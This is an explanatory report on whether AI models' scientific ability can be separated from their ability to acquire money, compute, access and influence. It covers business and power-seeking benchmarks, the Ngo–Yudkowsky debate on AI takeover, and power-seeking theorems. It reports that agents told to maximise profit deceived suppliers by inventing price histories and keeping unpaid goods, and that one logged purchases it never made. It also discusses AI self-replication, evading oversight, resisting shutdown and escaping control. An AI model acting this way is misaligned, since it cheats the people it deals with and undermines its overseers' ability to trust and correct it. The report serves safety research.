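# Can scientific ability be separated from the ability to acquire resources in AI models?

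## What are the two abilities, and what would it mean to separate them?

Large AI models can solve scientific problems, and they can also run businesses, rent servers and persuade people. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, ask whether a developer could build a model that is very good at science but poor at these other tasks. *Scientific ability* here means skill at finding true answers to hard questions in mathematics, science and engineering, including forming and testing hypotheses. The *ability to acquire resources* means skill at gaining money, computing power, access to systems, or influence over people.

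The question matters to anyone who wants AI to find new medicines and materials without the risk of losing control of it. An AI system that escaped its operators' control would need servers to run on, and would have to pay for them or break into them. A model that was strong at science but lacked the skill to get such resources would pose much less of that risk. If the two abilities always occur together, developers will have to rely on other safety measures.

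### One model, two jobs

Suppose a company asks one model to find out why a chemical reaction keeps failing and to make a small business profitable. Both jobs resemble real ones.

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes something close to the chemistry job. OpenAI connected its model GPT-5.4 to Maria, an AI system with an automated laboratory that belongs to the firm Molecule.one. The reaction was Chan–Lam coupling, which joins carbon to nitrogen. GPT-5.4 picked out primary sulfonamides, a class of starting materials for which the reaction gives poor yields (the yield is the share of the possible product that chemists get). It then proposed adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, with the results of the first shaping the second, and the mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Human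 chemists chose which proposals to test and corrected some plans. They also repeated the reaction by hand on 14 pairs of starting materials, and 11 pairs gave more product than before. The reason the additive helps is still unknown.

Predicting a failure without a laboratory is harder. *Crucible* (2026) tested AI agents on chemistry research tasks and required them to predict reaction yields. For reactions with a measured yield below 20%, only one prediction in 140 came within ten percentage points of the measured value. One agent predicted 80% for a reaction that yields 0.5%.

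*Vending-Bench 2* simulates the business job. Its developer, Andon Labs, tests AI models by having them run businesses. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine, and tries to have as much money in the bank as possible after one simulated year. It searches for suppliers, emails them, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries come late, and customers demand refunds. Sales vary with the weekday, the season, the weather and the price. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to Andon Labs, the best models work at a steady rate all year and get low prices by haggling or finding a better supplier.

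Real shops are harder to run because the agent must also deal with people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let one run a shop in its San Francisco office, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. An agent that ran a café for Andon Labs did better with people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that it advertised for a barista, screened résumés, held phone interviews and made offers. Another Andon Labs agent took orders from about 25 journalists at once, lost track of several, and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them.

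| Sub-skill | In the chemistry job | In the business job | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Telling the effect of an additive from that of a solvent | Telling the effect of a price from that of the weather | Yes |
| Planning | Designing a second round of reactions from the results of the first | Ordering stock in time, with another supplier in reserve | Yes |
| Long memory | Keeping track of thousands of reactions | Keeping track of a year's orders and promises | Yes |
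| Modelling people | Writing a proposal that chemists will think worth testing | Guessing what customers want and when a supplier is bluffing | Partly |
| Negotiation | Hardly any | Getting a fair price | No |
| Computer security | Hardly any | Recognising fraud; in a dishonest business, breaking into accounts | No |
| Chemistry | A great deal | None | No |

Scientific work and acquiring resources both use causal reasoning, planning and long memory, which is the reason to doubt that the two abilities can be separated. In 2021, AI safety researchers debated how deep this overlap goes. A shared name is little evidence of a shared skill, though. "Planning" covers both designing a grid of experiments and deciding to keep a spare supplier, and a model could conceivably be good at one and bad at the other.

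### How models come by their abilities

A modern AI model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages at length. In *pretraining*, the model learns patterns from a very large collection of text and other data, much of it from the internet. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiology images. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs and the developer's program rewards the good ones. This works especially well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code.

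Each of these stages can contribute to both abilities. The internet contains chemistry papers and sales manuals, so a model probably learns a little of both during pretraining. A computer can score a bank balance as easily as a mathematical answer, so reinforcement learning could in principle improve either ability.

Most of the relevant tests involve an *agent*, an AI system that chooses a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent's *scaffold* is the program that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and instructions. A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

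An agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and its scaffold. In the chemistry project, Maria analysed the raw data and gave GPT-5.4 structured results, so GPT-5.4 did not have to keep ten thousand reactions in memory. Vending-Bench 2 likewise provides tools for notes and reminders. Some of what looks like a shared ability in the table above may therefore come from the scaffold rather than the model, and anyone can add a scaffold.

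### Four kinds of resource

Resource acquisition includes gaining money, computing power, access and influence. Money is the easiest to measure. An agent can rent computing power or divert it from other programs on the same machine. Access means accounts, passwords and administrator rights. Influence means getting people to do or believe things, whether by honest argument or by deceit.

Some evidence suggests that the skills involved in acquiring resources do not improve together. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results from 2025 in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o the tasks a model would have to perform to copy itself to new machines. Both did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks were mixed. Those models are long out of date, and their scores don't show how well current models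 would do, but the uneven results are a reason not to treat resource acquisition as a single ability.

However, a model can use one of the four kinds of resources to get another. Money can buy computing power, a stolen password can give access to a bank account, and a persuaded employee can hand over a password. A model that is bad at earning money might therefore get it in another way.

Access also overlaps with scientific ability by definition. Finding an unknown flaw in software means correctly answering a hard engineering question, and using the flaw to break in is resource acquisition. A model that is excellent at all of engineering is unlikely to be bad at finding ways into computers, unless someone has deliberately removed that ability. Only evidence can settle whether scientific ability can be separated from the ability to gain money or influence, because the definitions allow either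 answer.

### Ability, propensity and opportunity

*Ability* is what a model can do when it tries. *Propensity* is what it tends to do without being asked. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to tell someone how to make a bioweapon but refrains. *Opportunity* is what a model's surroundings let it do.

GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, showed an ability to acquire resources in Vending-Bench 2. It had instructions to make money, and on average it turned its $500 into about $15,500.

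*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured models' propensity to seek power by putting seven leading models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and giving them routine chores. One chore was to create a user account that could only read log files, which gave the model an opportunity to grant itself unrestricted administrator rights as well. The paper counted as power-seeking any attempt to gain resources, evade oversight or resist shutdown beyond what the task needed. Across 2,800 tasks, the corrected rate was between 0 and about 5% for each model. The test detected power-seeking every time when the prompt told models outright to seek power, so the low rates are not due to the test being unable to detect it.

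How restrained a model is depends on the setting, so a model that is restrained as a caretaker can still be unscrupulous as a trader. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes three models that were told to maximise profit, and all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

Opportunity is simpler. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls it *affordances* and gives the example of cloud accounts. A model that can create them and manage their passwords can allocate computing power to itself, but without that access it cannot, however skilled it is. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as requiring sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. On that view, removing any one of the three would prevent loss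 of control for as long as it stayed removed.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines "power-seeking" as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources whatever the goal. This makes it a propensity, distinct from the ability to acquire resources. For example, a vending agent that makes a profit honestly shows the ability without the propensity.

Tests confuse ability and propensity easily, and there is a formal reason why. In the standard model of ability testing, a test-taker with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty *b* with probability

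P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and *a* sets how sharply success depends on ability. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that propensities need a different curve, because one can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. Theirs multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

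Here θ is the strength of the tendency, success is likely only when θ is between the limits *b₁* and *b₂*, and *A* scales the peak to 1. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth $15 on average and the long shot $5. A reckless chooser who takes the long shot and a timid one who takes the certain $10 both do worse on average than if they took the middle option, even if they can do the arithmetic. In experiments on six families of models, the researchers predicted behaviour better from ability and propensity together than from either alone.

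In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up businesses and run them on the open market with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all fifteen lost money and that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with no sales because it spent so little. That ranking rewards caution at least as much as business skill, and 77 hours is a short time to run a business.

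### Five senses of separation

People who say the two abilities can or cannot be separated may mean any of five things, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Sense | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Across models | Two models are equally good at science, and one gains far more resources when both try | Over many models, the science score all but fixes the resource score |
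| In training | A model trains on science alone, and its resource scores stay flat | Its resource scores climb along with its science scores |
| By removal | After the change, the model fails at gaining resources even with expert prompting, and its science scores hold | Science scores drop too, or a little retraining brings the skill back |
| By design | A system answers hard scientific questions but gains nothing when someone adds tools and a goal | A simple scaffold turns its answers into working plans for gaining resources |
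| By permission | Safeguards hold against people who try to get round them, and scientists can still do their work | Users or the model itself get round them, or the research needs the very actions they block |

Separation across models takes the least work to look for, because the scores already exist, but it is easy to misread. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 in Vending-Bench 2, less than the older Opus 5's $11,182. That gap could be chance, since Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way on the Opus 5 figure, so it is weak evidence of separation even if Opus 5.5 is the better scientist. Even a large gap would leave the cause unknown. One developer may have trained its model on negotiation, and another may have trained its model to be cautious. Neither fact would show how learning more chemistry affects a model's ability to earn money.

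A training experiment can show whether teaching a model science also makes it better at acquiring resources, because it compares the model with its own earlier self. But an unchanged score on a business test is hard to interpret. The model may have picked up plenty of business skill in pretraining, gain none from chemistry, and still be very good at acquiring resources. Or the test may be so hard that the model scores zero both before and after training. A developer who finds separation in training learns that more science training adds no further danger of this kind, but learns little about how much danger was there to begin with.

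Removal starts from the abilities a model already has. It could fail even where training shows no transfer (improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another), since both skills might rely on the same planning abilities from pretraining, and damaging those would hurt both. It could also succeed where training does show transfer. Suppose training on science makes a model better at planning, which in turn makes it better at running a shop. A developer might still be able to erase what the model knows about opening cloud accounts or negotiating with suppliers without affecting its planning. The model might regain that knowledge, though, because a good planner with a browser can look things up.

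Failures of the other kinds of separation in present models do not rule out separation by design, which concerns systems that may not exist yet. LawZero has proposed a system that would estimate what is true and have no goals of its own. The organisation says that agency rests on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and that it wants to limit the first two (opportunity and propensity, in this report's terms) while pursuing the third. LawZero does not claim that the system would be bad at gaining resources if somebody put it in a scaffold and gave it a goal, so showing that it could gain resources this way would not refute LawZero's claim.

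Separation by permission depends least on the model and most on the people around it. The chemistry project with GPT-5.4 worked partly this way, since chemists selected the proposals that entered the laboratory, reviewed the experimental plans and kept control of the equipment. These safeguards did not depend on GPT-5.4 being bad at business. Safeguards can work even if the two abilities are inseparable in every other sense, but in that case a model that gets past them still has both abilities.

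## Why would skill at science bring skill at gaining resources?

In September 2021, AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in two long text chats how far scientific work and acquiring resources draw on the same skills. Yudkowsky, who works at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that training an AI to be a powerful enough scientist would, by default, produce a system that could also take over the world. Ngo thought an AI could be a powerful scientist and still be far from able to take over the world.

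Yudkowsky expected that whoever first built very powerful AI would have between three months and two years to stop others from building a version that destroyed the world, and would need the AI's help to do it. Ngo suggested using the AI for research on AI safety, which he regarded as a hard scientific problem. That plan only works if AI becomes good at research well before it becomes good at seizing power, so they had a practical reason to care whether the two abilities can be separated.

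Taking over the world is an extreme form of resource acquisition. A model could be nowhere near it and still be good at earning money, so failing to find models today that seek to take over is little evidence about more ordinary forms. Ngo also used "agentic" to mean a combination of large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. Motivation is a matter of propensity, and several of the arguments below concern only motivation or only ability.

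Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any of his points as the main one, because his arguments depend on what the other person doubts. His points appear here as replies to Ngo.

### Searching for actions that score well

Yudkowsky described a very general kind of problem, in which a solver searches a set of possible inputs for one that leads to a high-scoring result. If x is the input, f is how the world responds to it, and s is the score of that response, the solver wants an x that makes s(f(x)) large. For the failing chemical reaction, x is a choice of additive, f is what happens in the flask, and s is the yield. For the vending business, x is a set of prices and orders, f is what customers and suppliers do, and s is the bank balance.

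The fact that two tasks both involve searching for options that score well doesn't show by itself that skill at one brings skill at the other. A chess program searches for moves that score well, and it can do nothing else. Ngo pointed out, in a written argument he circulated later that month, that systems much less general than people had expected had succeeded at chess, Go, StarCraft, Dota and protein folding. Yudkowsky had already agreed in the chats that AI can beat humans at quite a few tasks without being able to search generally enough even to try to take over the world. So Yudkowsky's argument also needs a claim about what training finds.

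Developers train models by *gradient descent*, which makes many small changes to the weights, each reducing the model's error a little. A hard task contains many subproblems. A model could in principle learn a separate solution to each, but Yudkowsky thought that gradient descent would usually find patterns that work for many subproblems before it found all the separate solutions. He pointed to the human brain, which has a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but can design cars without a region for doing so. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and people with the same genes later built nuclear power stations. He also cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which turned out to be far more general than the economist Robin Hanson had expected. Hanson had thought AI would need separate training in many fields, with little carrying over between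 them.

A system with these patterns only has to apply them to a new target. Yudkowsky compared the scientist to a system that drives red cars. Even if its maker never trained it on blue cars, it will be able to drive them, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. The maker could still try to build a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. Yudkowsky thought that a system that can't drive blue cars at all was also possible in principle, but that the first red-car driver gradient descent found would probably be able to drive blue cars too.

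The comparison assumes much of what is in dispute. Paint makes no difference to driving, but nobody knows whether chemistry differs from bargaining as a red car differs from a blue one, or as a car differs from a sailing boat. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never had much luck explaining what the tasks have in common. Instead, he argued that people who don't know the machinery behind two abilities will imagine them to be more separate than they are. In a later conversation, published in February 2022, he gave the example of a watch, whose second and minute hands could seem to move for unconnected reasons until somebody opens the case and finds that they share a battery and a timing mechanism.

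Ngo answered that ignorance also biases people the other way, since we tend to lump together abilities whose mechanisms we don't understand. Yudkowsky agreed, giving the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any being that can see can also hear. If ignorance can bias the estimate either way, it isn't a reason to adjust the estimate in one particular direction.

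### What evolution rewarded

Ngo drew a different lesson from biology. He argued that evolution optimised human brains very little for science and a great deal for something like gaining power, because our ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings and their societies rewarded people who took over the tribe. He concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. An AI scientist would therefore have a comparative disadvantage at taking over, meaning that its advantage over humans would be smaller there than in science. Yudkowsky accepted the literal claim "in a certain broad sense", but he thought Ngo would overestimate how good at science an AI could become before it also became good at taking over.

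Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed about one difference between brains and neural networks. Children have to relearn what their parents knew, because genes do not carry that knowledge. Ngo called this the genomic bottleneck, and it favours brains that can learn almost anything. Neural networks face no bottleneck as tight during training. Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck is one reason humans generalise so widely, and thought that a theorem-prover built without a similar one would be slower to generalise to taking over the world.

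In his written case, Ngo doubted that humans had acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking, because chimpanzees' brains are so similar to ours and we parted from them so recently. He explained the gap between us and chimps by our bigger brains, some small adaptations for learning from other people, and the culture we grow up in. On this view, chimps have a fairly general intelligence that was never directed at science. A human-level AI trained only to answer questions would be in the opposite position, and would find real-world tasks nearly as hard as chimps find science unless somebody trained it on them.

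Beth Barnes, who commented on a draft, objected that predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than living in a chimp society and doing science. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky's position was too strong to be defended this way. He may be right, but that doesn't answer her objection. Causal reasoning and planning are useful for both predicting and influencing the world, and it is hard to think of anything as useful for both living in a chimp society and doing science.

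Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to a measurable disagreement when they discussed whether an AI that designs tiny machines could be superhuman at engineering without also being superhuman at manipulating people. "Perhaps, but not by default," said Yudkowsky. Ngo proposed measuring how much extra reward the system gets in training from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. If modelling humans earned hardly any extra reward, he saw little reason for training to produce the ability. Yudkowsky replied that humans developed nuclear power as a by-product of abilities that evolution had rewarded for other reasons. Ngo thought this only happened because of the genomic bottleneck, the limit on how much information genes can pass on, and they moved on.

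Ngo's measure is useful because a developer could estimate it for a particular training task. But it would miss any ability that a model automatically gains along with another, and those are the abilities Yudkowsky was worried about.

### From theorem-proving to science

Yudkowsky conceded most about mathematics. If a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim in number theory, would somehow save the world, he thought developers could plausibly, though not certainly, get one by building a "shallow mind". This system would learn an enormous number of proof patterns by playing against itself, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. It would need an outer program to direct its search, as the game-playing system AlphaZero has, but that program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. Ngo had in mind a more ambitious system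 that understood mathematics more deeply than any human and perhaps understood nothing else.

A computer can check such a proof line by line, without anyone needing to find it convincing. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science is riskier.

One reason, which Ngo guessed before Yudkowsky stated it, is that people have to understand and judge scientific results. A system rewarded for human approval has to learn what humans approve of, which is part of the skill of influencing them. It may also learn to produce work that earns good ratings instead of good work. Ngo asked whether training could at least tilt a system so that it spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system that designs tiny machines spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, that would be lethal. He added that an AI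 does not sort its thoughts into the part we like and the part we don't. This reason applies less to sciences where results can be measured without relying on human judgment. For example, a chemist can measure a yield regardless of what anyone thinks of the proposal that led to it, and a developer can reward the system based on that measurement.

Science also requires hypotheses about the real world, so a system that does science has to model the world. Ngo saw this as a matter of degree. He contrasted a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider with what a creature sees and hears as it controls its own body. A system that learned mostly from data like the collider file might solve scientific problems with very little awareness that it was an AI or was being trained. Yudkowsky distinguished whether science requires a self-model from whether developers would build a system so close to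 having one that it could acquire one by accident. Ngo thought such an accident unlikely. Self-modelling is built deeply into almost every organism, and he expected an AI to develop it only under strong pressure in training. Evidence from today's chatbots can't settle whether it could arise by accident, because developers deliberately train them to describe themselves as AI.

Yudkowsky granted that an AI that only analysed data it had no part in collecting would lack an important property of a working scientist. He called it "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science".

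Yudkowsky's remaining reason was that scientists design experiments. This requires a system to search for a set-up whose consequences will differ depending on which hypothesis is true, which means planning to cause particular effects. Ngo replied that causal influence, too, comes in degrees, and that good science needs much less of it than running a company does. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the machinery needed to have any. He compared this to making mRNA vaccines in the 16th century, when making one would have been about as hard as making a hundred million because both require the same technology. Ngo's view also assumed that a system can have a little or a lot of the ability to reason about its own effects, depending on its training data. He did not expect Yudkowsky to accept this.

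They did find a test, which is that a system with only a shallow grasp of how to cause effects should fail on examples slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky had already seen from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, that multiplying 27 by 18 and finding the area of a rectangle of 27 by 18 metres are closely related skills. He therefore couldn't use the example he would have liked, a model that learns the first skill but not the second.

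Ngo's most concrete example was memory. An agent trained on experiments that last a few hours or days may reason very well over that time but lose track of what it is doing if run for a month, because it was never trained to remember for that long. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting a system's attention span was a sensible precaution, but he did not think such precautions were enough to ensure safety. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (pieces of words), went on to handle about 4,000, a tenfold increase that did not surprise Ngo.

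This example is now out of date. In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, the best models run a business steadily for a whole simulated year. This doesn't refute Ngo's general claim, because developers may have deliberately trained these models for long tasks, and the benchmark provides tools for taking notes. But long research projects also need long memory, so anyone who wants an AI to carry them out will probably end up giving it this ability.

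### Does hard research need a goal?

In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo described two pictures of scientific discovery. In the first, a scientist has to pursue a goal actively, choosing hypotheses and testing them. In the second, discovery depends on flashes of insight, which come from a kind of pattern-matching that has little to do with the real-world consequences of the ideas. Yudkowsky said the first was true and the second false. He argued that insights come to people who were looking in the right places, and that even people who look by intuition have trained that intuition on past success and failure. Ngo thought this was probably right about humans, but perhaps only because evolution had prepared us so badly for science. He gave the example of sport, which our bodies are much better prepared for. A coach can tell a player what to practise, and the player then relies almost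 entirely on intuition.

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett later gave a more systematic argument for active pursuit in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (2024). They consider only very large projects, such as curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Nobody knows in advance which actions will complete such a project, so one can specify only the result, not a list of actions. The obstacles are varied and hard to foresee, so an AI cannot have memorised a way round each of them, and working out every answer in advance would take far more computation than working out answers as problems arise. An AI that can finish such a project must therefore be able to work out which actions still lead to the result when it meets a new obstacle, and take them.

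They call such behaviour approximately *consequentialist*. (The word is also the name of a theory in ethics, which is not what they mean.) Their definition of a consequentialist goal comes to this:

P(success | outcome, actions) = P(success | outcome)

You can judge whether the AI met the goal from the outcome alone, without knowing which actions led to it. A rule such as "always act kindly" is different, because you have to look at someone's actions to judge whether they kept it.

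Gillen and Barnett add that an AI researcher would have to direct its own learning. Scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which estimate difficult integrals by random sampling, because they needed them. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley could work out how nerves fire because somebody had noticed that certain squid have nerve fibres large enough to insert an electrode into. If a human had to decide each time what the AI should learn next, research would move little faster than human speed.

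Gillen and Barnett note that different resources limit a project at different times. They also argue that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another of roughly the same class. If a shortage of money belongs to that class, a great AI researcher would probably be good at raising money too. Otherwise, the argument doesn't show this. Human research gives some reason to doubt that it belongs, since the physicists at Los Alamos did not have to raise their own budget.

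The paper qualifies its conclusion: the AI need not pursue its goal perfectly, and it can also obey constraints such as "don't kill". Goal-directedness comes in degrees. According to the paper, GPT-4 could look goal-directed on tasks close to its training data, but often stopped doing so when it met a new kind of obstacle. The argument also applies only to an AI that does the whole project. When GPT-5.4 improved a chemical reaction, human chemists chose which of its proposals to test. Ngo expected people to keep filling such gaps, and while they do, an AI can contribute a great deal to science without being able to handle everything that comes up.

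An AI may also plan for people without acting itself. Ngo distinguished a system that writes the best plan for an imagined situation from one that pursues a goal in its actual situation. Yudkowsky granted that the pure planner might be somewhat safer, but said it could become the second kind if someone gave it the actual world as its imagined situation. This seems right about ability, because a system that can write a working plan for gaining money already has most of the ability to gain it, even if it does not have the goal of carrying the plan out.

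### Why almost any goal is a reason to gain resources

People often confuse the argument about shared skills with a different one about what an AI would want, called *instrumental convergence*. It holds that a few things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all tend to pursue them. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that only wants there to be more paperclips. MIRI argues that even this AI would want to gain control of resources. By the same reasoning, an AI that only wanted to cure cancer would want money and laboratories.

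*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) divides the idea into claims of increasing strength: that resources would help most agents reach their goals, that most agents will pursue resources, and that they will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks that writers move too easily from one claim to the next. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

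Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. Most of the theorems build on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad sets out in simplified form. An agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state s gives a reward R(s), and rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) at each step. Turner and colleagues define the power that a state gives the agent as

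Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts optimally. E is the average over the different rewards the states might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore how well the agent could do from s, averaged over many possible goals.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three places where it could stay, and cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states. In 18 of them the best reward is in the room, so most possible goals favour going in. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one state offers all the options of another (or a copy of them) and perhaps more, it gives at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Under similar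 conditions, an optimal agent will tend to move towards the larger set of options. Shutdown offers only one option, so optimal agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents will also tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad objects to that step because an agent that likes to keep its options open won't necessarily take everything within reach. He cites another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. An agent can also seek power in Turner's sense for a harmless goal. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales will try to get into a good position to save them.

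He then asks what would happen if the designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there, which would give designers an easy way to make AI safe. A reasonable objection is that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, but accepting this objection means giving up the idea that one can predict what an agent will do by counting its options.

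In the theorems, "most goals" means most ways of rearranging the rewards. The strongest objection is that training does not choose goals by rearranging rewards at random. Thorstad says that he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reverse is also a possible set of values, but he was always unlikely to have it. How likely a trained model is to have dangerous goals depends on its training, which the theorems do not cover.

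Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models already understand morality too well to make crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, now long out of date, whether it would give everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it declined. A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it will act. Newer models that Andon Labs told to maximise profit deceived their suppliers. But Azarm and colleagues found that models rarely sought power they didn't need during routine tasks, and nobody could have derived either result from a theorem about optimal agents.

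Both results, like nearly everything else in this debate, concern what models tend to do. The theorems assume every agent has perfect skill from the start and describe what it would then choose, so they cannot show whether a model that is excellent at chemistry would be any good at earning money.

Instrumental convergence can still affect ability through training. Suppose a developer rewards a model for scientific results in an environment where it can also obtain extra computing time. The extra time helps the model get results and earn more reward, so training will make the model better at obtaining it. Training on a set of geometry problems would not have this effect, because the model has no opportunity to obtain extra computing time.

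### What each view predicts

Neither side made many precise forecasts, but their views lead to different expectations about trained models.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Ngo's view |
|---|---|---|
| Can a system be superhuman at proving theorems and poor at gaining resources? | Plausibly | Yes |
| A strong AI scientist has only ever answered questions. How well does it run a business? | Well, if it is strong enough | Badly, until somebody trains it to |
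| Which ability becomes strongly superhuman first? | Science brings the other soon after | Science, by a wide margin |
| What would reduce the link between the abilities? | Keeping to narrow tasks such as formal proofs | Avoiding rewards for long-term goals in rich environments |

Success in mathematics does not help to decide between them. In a comment on Ngo's written case, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers, before the world ends. He thought that designing machinery that proteins could build was a different order of problem.

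Science is more informative. In the later conversation, Yudkowsky doubted that larger versions of GPT-3 would soon write correct scientific papers. If a model did learn to do real science, he thought, its developers had probably trained it past the point where its thinking was safely shallow. But he could not entirely rule out a model that did science with 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. Models now contribute to science, although their training differs too much from GPT-3's for this to clearly prove him wrong. Either they have acquired the general patterns he described, in which case they should also be good at gaining resources, or they are the shallow scientists he found hard to imagine, in which case they need not be. Testing the same models on both scientific tasks and tasks that involve gaining resources would help show which is true.

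He also said that it would be "quite weird" for AIs to spend a long time running their own companies while they were still not much good at science. This remark makes his view easier to test in today's models. Much of what he told Ngo concerned systems well above human level, so if current models showed only a weak link between the two abilities, he could reply that they are not yet strong enough.

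Ngo's position also leaves room for scientific skill without skill at gaining resources, depending on how developers train their models. He distinguished three kinds of training: learning from text and other data, reinforcement learning on bounded tasks, and reinforcement learning that rewards long-term goals in rich environments. He thought a catastrophe, if one happened, would probably come from systems trained mainly on long-term goals. He expected those systems to be a long way off, since feedback from the real world is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky doubted that building the environments would delay developers for long.

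In the first chat, Ngo also said he would have been "significantly less optimistic" if it had been impossible to train language models to reason without first training them on tasks in complex environments. GPT-3 could do some reasoning after learning only from text, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers resembles the bounded tasks that worried him less, while training a model to work for hours with a browser and a command line is much closer to what he feared.

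## How good are current models at gaining money, access and influence?

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about what future systems would be able to do. Testers can now measure what current models do when told to gain a resource. Because the tester gives the model its goal, these tests measure ability and reveal little about how inclined models are to seek resources on their own. Far more of the tests concern money than anything else.

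### A simulated year of business

Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending business, grew out of a simpler version from February 2025. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes that version mainly as a test of whether a model can stay coherent over a very long job, but also as a measure of the ability to acquire capital, which many imagined AI disasters would require. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, misreading a delivery schedule, forgetting an order, or going into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around when the model ran out of room for earlier messages, so memory limits don't seem to explain them.

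In the second version, the model pays $2 a day for its spot, and the run ends early if it is unable to pay the fee more than ten days in a row. The final score counts only money in the bank, not unsold stock. Andon Labs usually averages five runs per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, but this is not the score of a person who played through the year.

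The record has almost tripled since the benchmark came out. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had overtaken Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the later figures come from Andon Labs.

| When | Record holder | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | about $5,500 | 9% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
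| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |

A straight line fitted to the record scores rises by $822 a month. At that pace, models would reach the human estimate in about five years, but the history is too short to forecast 2031 reliably. The best Chinese models are about 111 days behind the best Western ones. One of them, GLM-5.2, made $8,314, slightly more than Opus 4.6.

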